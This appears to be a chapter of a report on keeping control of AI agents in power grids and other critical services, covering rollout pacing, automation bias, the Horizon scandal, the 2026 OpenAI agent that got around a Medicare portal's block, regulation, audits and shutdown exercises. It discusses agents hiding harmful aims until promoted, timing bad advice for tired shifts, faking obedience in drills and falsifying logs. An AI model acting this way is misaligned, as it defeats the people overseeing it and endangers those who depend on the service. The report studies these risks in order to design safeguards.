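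A regulator can also use the formula to calculate how fast use can grow without exceeding a chosen limit on exposure. If the regulator will accept at most 20% exposure to a defect that takes a year to surface, it can't let use double more often than every six months.

The formula exaggerates the danger, partly because adoption usually slows as a market fills up, since the keenest customers buy first. Suppose the ratio of sites with the system to sites without it doubles, rather than the share of all sites that have it. The ratio starts at 5 to 95 and reaches 80 to 95 after four doublings, so about 46% of sites are exposed instead of 80%.

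The example also exaggerates the danger of faster expansion because it ignores that some faults can surface sooner when a system is used more. A one-in-a-million error appears more quickly across forty sites than at one. Suppose the 12-month defect surfaces after a fixed total amount of use, which takes 12 months to reach when use doubles every six months. If use doubles every three months, the sites reach the same total after about eight and a half months, when 35% of them have the system. That is worse than the 20% under slower expansion, but far better than the 80% that would have the system if the defect still took 12 months to surface.

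Other faults take time to appear, however many sites use the system. An error in handling snow shows up only in winter, and people lose skills gradually. Before approving a rapid expansion, a regulator should therefore ask which faults would be this slow to appear.

### Good behaviour before promotion

All of these calculations assume that a system behaves the same way before and after it spreads. This assumption can be wrong even if the system isn't hiding anything, because the company observes the agent at one level of authority and then gives it another. An agent that only adjusts voltages has never had the chance to cut off a hospital, so the company can't tell from its perfect record whether it would.

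A strategically capable agent could create the same gap on purpose. If it wanted more authority and understood that managers give more to reliable systems, it would behave well throughout the trial. Going more slowly wouldn't help, because a patient, dishonest agent would behave as well as an honest one through ten more years as an adviser. In the formula, an ordinary defect surfaces after some number of months that nobody chose. Ordinary software can also fail late, but a dishonest agent could deliberately wait until every site had installed it and people could no longer respond.

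A company can at least avoid changing two things at once by raising the agent's authority at one site while keeping it as an adviser at the other 39. This would expose unintentional gaps in what the agent has learned, such as which lines supply hospitals. It would also catch an agent with hidden harmful aims if it acted on them as soon as it gained authority at the first site, but not if it waited until it had authority at all 40.

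For that case the company needs limits that work whatever the agent's goals are, so Narayanan and Kapoor's idea of control without alignment is useful here. The relay in the control room keeps restraining the agent when the agent changes its behaviour. The Hugging Face attack is a warning that such limits may fail in practice. OpenAI's failures were mostly ordinary, so Narayanan and Kapoor may be right that control needs no scientific breakthrough, but one of the world's best-funded AI companies still found it hard.

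There is little evidence so far of AI systems waiting until they are given more authority before they misbehave. The agents in the 2026 incidents overstepped early and often, which made them easier to catch. But a system that was waiting successfully would not have caused any incidents yet, so incident records would not reveal it.

### Driverless taxis and automatic trading

Driverless taxis are an example of gradual deployment that has worked fairly well. In December 2023, a car belonging to Waymo, Google's sister company, hit a pickup truck being towed at an odd angle in Phoenix. A few minutes later, a second Waymo car hit the same truck. Both cars had the same defect in how they predicted the truck's movement. Nobody was hurt, and within about a month Waymo had updated the software in its whole fleet, which was then only a few hundred cars.

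Its competitor Cruise had a far worse accident in San Francisco that October. A human driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about six metres as it tried to pull over. California suspended the company's driverless permits 22 days later, and Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars. The correction came too late for the woman, but it came early for everyone else because 950 cars are a tiny fraction of America's traffic and people could easily travel another way. Others nearly missed the chance to learn from the accident, though, because Cruise at first left the dragging out of its report to the federal regulator.

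Both faults were visible as soon as they did harm, and each involved one car at a time. Share trading went differently. Ze Shen Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, uses the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010 as a precedent for gradual loss of control. Financial firms had taken years to hand much of their trading to fast algorithms, but that afternoon one very large sale set off a wave of automatic selling, and American shares lost almost $1 trillion in value and recovered in under half an hour.

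Introducing the algorithms slowly hadn't revealed the danger because it lay in how they reacted to one another. A firm could have tested its own program carefully for years and found nothing wrong. Chin notes that nobody died and that people didn't lose their autonomy, and the quick recovery also supports the optimists' view. But a grid run by forty interacting agents could fail in the same way, and hospital patients could be harmed before the price of electricity recovered.

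| | Driverless taxis, 2023 | Automatic trading, 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Did the fault show early? | Yes, in visible accidents | No, it needed many programs acting together |
| Could people go back? | Easily, since few relied on the cars | Prices recovered, but firms kept the algorithms |
| Was use still limited? | Yes, to several hundred cars in each fleet | No, algorithms were already common |

SMART falls somewhere between the two. Going back to planning without it should be easy while managers still know how. But the FAA's regional trial covered only seven weeks of autumn, so a fault that appears only in heavy snow would first show up when every centre was already using SMART.

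## How to test laws, regulators and human oversight

If SMART misjudges heavy snow this winter, a local manager can reject its advice, the FAA can suspend it, and Congress can demand an audit. Opponents of the loss-of-control argument rely on institutional checks like these to catch what a short trial missed. Four questions help to judge whether a particular check would work:

1. Will the people responsible learn of the problem?
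2. Do they have the power to correct it?
3. Will they use that power?
4. Will they be fast enough?

The check fails if any of the four answers is no. Even if each answer has an 80% chance of being yes when the earlier ones are yes, all four will be yes only 41% of the time. More checks improve the odds unless they all fail for the same reason. If the shift manager, the safety inspector and the regulator all rely on the agent's own log, one false entry can mislead all three.

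### Human approval

The check closest to the AI is usually a person who approves its recommendations. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes one of the clearest experiments on this kind of check, in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to rate. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, so that the radiologists would come to trust them. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

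| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists got more than half the mammograms wrong when the suggestion was wrong. But the researchers had invented the suggestions, and no patient would suffer if a radiologist was careless. The figures also don't show how well the radiologists would have done with no suggestion at all. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports a simulated study of 223 health professionals that did make that comparison, and wrong advice made them significantly less accurate than they were unaided. Correct advice supposedly made a correct decision ten times as probable. This presumably refers to the odds, because a tenfold increase in probability would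 mean the unaided professionals were right at most 10% of the time.

Other research is more reassuring. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine recruited people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website that pays for small online tasks, and asked them about things they had no stake in, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. The evidence of bias was much weaker when experts did tasks from their own work, as they did in all four studies that found no bias. This suggests that people check an AI's advice more carefully when they have a reason to. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the size of the bias seems to depend on the task, the interface and who is accountable.

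Control-room operators are experts with a great deal at stake, which helps them oversee an AI. But they may have to judge a switching order during a storm, and people defer to an AI more when its answer is harder to verify. Showing them the AI's reasons doesn't reliably help and can increase their trust in bad advice.

Approval also can't catch the AI's failure to recommend a needed action. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes errors of commission, in which someone follows wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which someone fails to act because the AI didn't prompt them. If the agent fails to recommend cutting off one district to save the grid, the shift manager has no recommendation to review.

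Adding a second approver helps less than it seems to. If two operators each miss 55% of wrong recommendations, roughly the figure for the very experienced radiologists, and their mistakes are independent, about 30% will get past both. But both operators read the same persuasive, wrong advice, so they are likely to make the same mistakes more often than that. The company could make their mistakes more independent by having the second operator decide before she sees the recommendation.

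*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats oversight primarily as a problem of organisation. Overseers need to know that they may override the AI, and to practise on cases where it is known to be wrong. They also need to see how confident it is when they decide, and to be able to refuse its advice without harming their careers. A manager whose bonus depends on how many decisions she approves in an hour may notice a bad recommendation and still let it through. A 2018 study by Stevenson found that judges in Kentucky adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations but later drifted back to their earlier habits, so a test of human approval in the first month may be a poor guide to the third year.

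An AI agent capable of strategy could wait until the end of a night shift, when operators are likely to be tired, to give bad advice, whereas ordinary faulty software gives bad advice regardless of who is on duty.

### The Horizon scandal

In Britain's Post Office scandal, people with the power to act defended faulty software despite years of warnings. The software, Horizon, was an ordinary accounting system, not AI. Fujitsu supplied it, and the Post Office began installing it in branches in 1999. Errors in Horizon made money appear to be missing. The Post Office demanded that the people who ran the branches repay the supposed losses, and it prosecuted more than 700 of them for offences such as theft and false accounting.

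Branch managers complained about Horizon from its early years, and helpline staff told many of them that nobody else had the problem. The magazine Computer Weekly published several of their stories in 2009. In 2013, investigators hired by the Post Office reported defects in the software. The Post Office ended their work two years later. The High Court ruled in December 2019 that bugs in Horizon could cause false shortfalls. Parliament overturned hundreds of convictions at once in May 2024, about 25 years after the Post Office introduced the system. A public inquiry reported in 2025 that at least 13 people may have killed themselves as a result of the scandal.

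The Post Office learned of the problem and had the power to correct it, but it had strong reasons not to. Admitting the fault would have cast doubt on the convictions it had obtained and on a system all its branches depended on. The courts were a weak check because they presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone produced evidence to the contrary, and the Post Office and Fujitsu held most of that evidence.

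A welfare office could repeat this with an AI agent if it trusted the agent's records over claimants' documents. An inspector could check for this by following a few complaints through the office. The complaints should reach someone who can see all of them together and who had no part in buying the agent.

Horizon could not act strategically and didn't need to, because its owner defended it. An agent that could write convincing reports about its own accuracy would make that defence easier.

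### Regulating a service that people can't do without

A regulator's power depends on whether people can manage without what it regulates. California could suspend Cruise's permits because passengers could take another taxi. An electricity regulator can't close the only company that supplies a city. It could order the company to remove its AI agent, but if the operators who knew how to run the grid without the agent had retired, obeying the order would cause the blackout the regulator was trying to prevent. The company's managers would know this, so the threat of such an order wouldn't worry them much.

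The regulator therefore has the most power before the company becomes dependent on the agent. It could refuse to let the agent operate switches until the company has shown that its staff can run the grid without it, and withdraw permission if they lose that ability.

Regulators also get much of their information from the organisations they supervise. In American air traffic control, the FAA both runs the service and regulates aviation safety, so it is partly supervising itself when it judges SMART.

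### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The portal had refused the agent some information, and the agent found a way around the block, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September, as SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) reports. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records, and Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact relatively minor. No patient's care depended on the portal, so the case is mainly useful as a test of how the checks performed.

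Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages released in parliament. The agent broke in early on 19 June, Canberra time (18 June UTC). The table uses Canberra dates.

| Event | Date | Days since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| The agent breaks in | 19 June | 0 |
| OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident | By 12 August | 54 |
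| OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 10 September | 83 |
| Agency staff see the email | 11 September | 84 |
| They confirm that the security flaw is real | 15 September | 88 |
| The prime minister's office learns of it | 19 September | 92 |

OpenAI sent its email to a public address for cybersecurity tips that staff checked once a day. Albanese complained that the company had taken "way too long" to tell the government. His complaint was fair, but nine of the 92 days passed inside the government. Those nine days were also much too long if Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke is right about how quickly flaws are now exploited. According to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, he said that AI had cut the time between finding a flaw and exploiting it from about two and a half years to about ten hours.

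The government didn't discover the break-in itself, and nobody was obliged to report it. Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both told parliament they could currently choose whether to notify the government and would welcome a law requiring it. The Australian Federal Police hadn't opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

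On 10 November Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. He promised a regulator that could impose significant penalties, and his government plans to introduce the necessary legislation in 2027. He told reporters that the recommendations included mandatory reporting, but Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes wording that the government should "consider" it. The government hasn't published the review's findings, so outsiders can't check whether the recommendations deal with what went wrong.

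A reporting deadline would have removed only part of the delay. If the law had required OpenAI to report the break-in within 72 hours of learning of it, and assuming it first knew on 12 August, the prime minister's office would have been told 26 days sooner, after 66 days instead of 92. Most of the remaining delay came before OpenAI noticed the break-in, which it found by looking back through what it described as "billions of agent evaluation and training runs".

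To shorten that part, somebody has to watch the agents while they work. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said new monitoring lets staff stop training if a model uses the internet in a way it shouldn't. The parliamentary committee he was addressing wants independent experts inside the leading AI companies to report incidents. Whether those experts would have found this incident sooner depends on whether they could see training runs in progress or only the company's later reports.

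### Laws and guidance

The European Union's AI Act classes an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component in running road traffic or critical digital infrastructure, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. The control-room agent would probably qualify, but a tool that only forecasts demand might not. The supplier of a high-risk system must design it so that the people overseeing it can stay alert to automation bias, override the system, and stop it in a "safe state". Because a whole grid has no safe state, that last requirement would mean little for the electricity company without a fallback.

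The EU has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). Under the Act's transitional rule, most systems already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly. A private company that buys an agent now could use it for years without having to meet the duties.

American state laws mostly apply to the companies that develop AI. Stix and colleagues note that California's Senate Bill 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents, including loss of control. But a loss of control counts under the law only if it causes death or injury, so the Medicare break-in would not have qualified as one. Illinois will require outside audits of such developers starting in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), by the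 law firm Morrison Foerster.

Cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Australia and several other countries issued guidance for industrial control, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, in December 2025. Operational technology means the computers that control physical equipment. The guidance is sensible but voluntary. It advises operators to keep people responsible for decisions and to design systems to fail safely, and it warns against using language models to make safety decisions.

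Australia's more general guidance, *Defending against AI enabled cyber attacks*, advises organisations to name an executive accountable for the risks from attackers' AI and from their own. It also advises boards to tolerate brief outages of internet-facing services so that staff can install patches faster. That trade-off may be reasonable for a customer website, but it would be dangerous in a control room.

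| Rule | Who has to comply | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Suppliers and users of the systems | Apply from 2 December 2027 |
| California's Senate Bill 53 | Developers of advanced models | In force |
| Illinois's outside audits | Developers of advanced models | Start in 2028 |
| Australia's planned AI law | Mainly AI companies | Bill planned for 2027 |
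| Guidance on industrial control | Nobody | Voluntary |

An AI company can make its model safer, but it doesn't decide whether a grid operator's staff keep practising how to run the grid without the AI. Most of these rules therefore address the AI's behaviour and leave how much the service depends on it to the operator or to older safety law.

### Audits and company promises

An outside auditor learns only what the company lets them see, as the limits on Wijk and colleagues' investigation at OpenAI showed. Even with full access, an auditor can miss rare faults. If one in 1,000 of an agent's decisions is bad, someone who checks 200 at random has only an 18% chance of finding a bad one. A strategic agent could lower that chance by behaving well in the kinds of cases auditors usually pick. Auditors can usually only write a report, so somebody else has to be willing to act on it.

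AI companies can act faster than auditors or legislatures because they control the models. After the Hugging Face attack in 2026, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra*. After one of its agents got around a limit on internet access in September, it announced a wider pause covering training, testing and tool use by its most capable models. The Wall Street Journal then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

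The pauses are weak evidence that OpenAI will stop in time, because they came after the incidents, and in June its staff saw no need to stop the hacking tests. The shelved release is better evidence, because OpenAI gave up a product over a test result before any customer had used it.

In February, Anthropic weakened its safety policy by removing the pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor. This exception applies when pausing is most expensive, so it removes much of the pledge's value. Yet in August, Anthropic announced that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

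An AI company may pause without having promised to, and may drop a promise when keeping it becomes expensive. A power company can't safely rely on voluntary pauses or on promises. It also has to consider that a supplier might responsibly withdraw a dangerous model immediately, which would cause an outage if the power company had no fallback.

### Withdrawing the AI in an exercise

Stix and colleagues recommend emergency plans that are easy to carry out. The only good way to find gaps in a plan is to try it. A plan should name the person who can suspend the AI, but that person also needs the right passwords at any hour and staff who can take over. Another possible gap is unclear responsibility between suppliers and operators, which Thapa and colleagues expect to delay the response to a failure in a grid company.

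Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, an opinion piece about military AI, proposes a suitable test. Adapted to the control room, it has four steps:

1. A designated manager withdraws the agent's authority.
2. Staff confirm from independent records that it has stopped.
3. They run the grid without it.
4. Observers time each step and record anything that continued after the order.

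The second step is easy to get wrong. In the article's hypothetical example, an operator suspends a logistics system and the main screen confirms the order, but another software agent that the system had delegated work to keeps redirecting shipments. The electricity company should therefore ignore the agent's reports about itself and check the switch positions and the records of the computer that grants access, neither of which the agent should be able to alter.

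If the agent keeps sending orders, the company knows that its control has failed, whereas missing records mean only that it hasn't verified its control. The article argues that the company should then have to justify leaving the agent's permissions in place, and should reduce them if it can't. This is a good rule for a company with practised operators. A company without them might cause a blackout by reducing the permissions all at once, so it would have to do so gradually while it trained people.

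The slowest result matters more than the average. Suppose staff regain control in five minutes in nine exercises but need two hours in the tenth. The average is 16.5 minutes, which looks adequate if serious harm begins after 30 minutes, but the company failed one exercise in ten. The AI Security Institute contained its test agents within about an hour of the alert, partly because nobody needed the agents. That case had no equivalent to the third step of the exercise.

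The company should repeat the exercise whenever it installs a new model or gives the agent a new tool or permission. One version should include a task that the agent can't finish without exceeding its authority. The agent fails the test if it finishes that task, even if the result is good.

### Finding weak points with STPA

An exercise tests only for failures that somebody has thought of. Engineers in safety-critical industries use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to find more of them systematically. *STAMP/STPA informed characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method to AI. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazardous conditions that could lead to them. They then map who controls what, including the orders given and the information returned. Finally, they ask how each order could be unsafe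 and what could cause that.

In the control room, the shift manager controls the agent through a stop command and watches it on a dashboard. The command could be unsafe in several ways:

- She doesn't give it, because the dashboard shows old data.
- She gives it while the agent is moving power from one line to another, and both lines overload.
- She gives it too late.
- She lets the agent resume before anyone has fixed the fault.

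The analysts might then discover that the dashboard gets its data through the agent. The company could fix this with a separate feed from the switches. Testing the agent alone would not have revealed the problem, because every part was working as its designers intended. Barrett and colleagues make the same point about AI, which can create a hazard even when it behaves exactly as its developers trained it to.

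This makes STPA well suited to dangers that come from dependence. Its use against a strategic AI is less certain. Barrett and colleagues have worked through only a simple arrangement with one controller, and they leave out alignment, groups of agents, self-modifying systems, and control shared between people and AI. An analyst can map the connections that exist today, but a strategic agent could make a new one, for instance by persuading a contractor to reset its password.

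### Warning indicators

STPA looks for weaknesses before anything has gone wrong, while warning indicators are signs that something may be starting to go wrong. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) borrows the idea from intelligence agencies, which use such signs to detect and track threats, and proposes seven for AI: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised gathering of resources, pursuit of an unintended goal in new situations, and gradual drift in behaviour.

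They combine these with a scale from 0 to 5. At level 1, the signs appear only in research. Isolated incidents in real use raise the level to 2, and consistent patterns across several deployments raise it to 3. Level 4 covers widespread incidents, concealment and measurable harm. At level 5, corrective measures no longer work.

Such a scale is most useful if an operator decides in advance what to do at each level. The electricity company could decide that after a single falsified record, the agent may only give advice until somebody has investigated. A tired manager then wouldn't have to argue for an expensive precaution in the middle of the night. The Post Office received plenty of warnings but had no rule requiring it to stop prosecuting people in response.

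The incidents of 2026 are hard to place on the scale because it separates research from real use. In the Medicare case, the agent was an internal OpenAI system, but it entered a real government's server. A low level on the scale is also ambiguous. It can mean that the AI is behaving well, that nobody is looking, or that the AI is successfully hiding its behaviour.

The seven indicators cover only the AI, not the people who would have to replace it. An operator should also track, for example, how long ago each shift last ran the grid by hand and what share of deliberately wrong recommendations staff approve. These measures would show growing dependence on the AI even if it never misbehaved.

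### When an exercise passes and the real check would fail

In a tabletop exercise, people talk through an invented incident without switching anything off. IST ran two of these, and Tkeshelashvili and colleagues conclude that they exposed a gap in understanding of what losing control of AI would mean. These exercises can reveal that nobody knows whom to call, but they can't show whether the grid would keep running.

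A live exercise is a better test, but withdrawing the agent from a working grid could cause a real blackout. A careful company would therefore begin in a simulator and then choose a mild day with its best operators on duty. These precautions make the exercise safer, but the result is less informative because they also make the test easier.

| How the exercise is made easy | What it fails to test | A harder version |
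|---|---|---|
| Staff know that there is a fault | Detection | Plant a fault in the simulator and wait |
| The best operators are on duty | Skill on the other shifts | Pick the shift at random |
| It lasts two hours | Tiredness and backlog | Continue for several days |
| One company takes part | Competition for repair crews | Include every company that uses the model |
| Stopping the AI costs nothing | Willingness to stop it | Have managers decide with real costs in front of them |

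Willingness is the hardest of these to test. A manager who withdraws the agent in an exercise gets praise for following the plan. In a real emergency, she might have to spend hundreds of millions of dollars based on an uncertain warning, then justify the decision if the warning was false. Past decisions are probably better evidence than exercises, so an inspector should ask when the company last stopped something profitable because of a safety concern, and what happened to the person who stopped it.

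A company that passes ten independent exercises could still have a failure rate of about 26%, by the same calculation as for the agents' clean runs. If the exercises were annual, they would take ten years, and the staff and the model would have changed in that time.

Ordinary software stops in an exercise for the same reasons it would stop in an emergency, provided the conditions match. An agent that wanted to keep its authority would have an extra reason to stop promptly when it recognised an exercise. Obeying a stop command therefore shows only that the agent was willing to obey on that occasion. The company can partly avoid this problem by having staff cut off the agent's access at the switches instead of asking it to stop. If they can do this without the agent's cooperation and then keep the power on, the result depends much less on what the agent wants.
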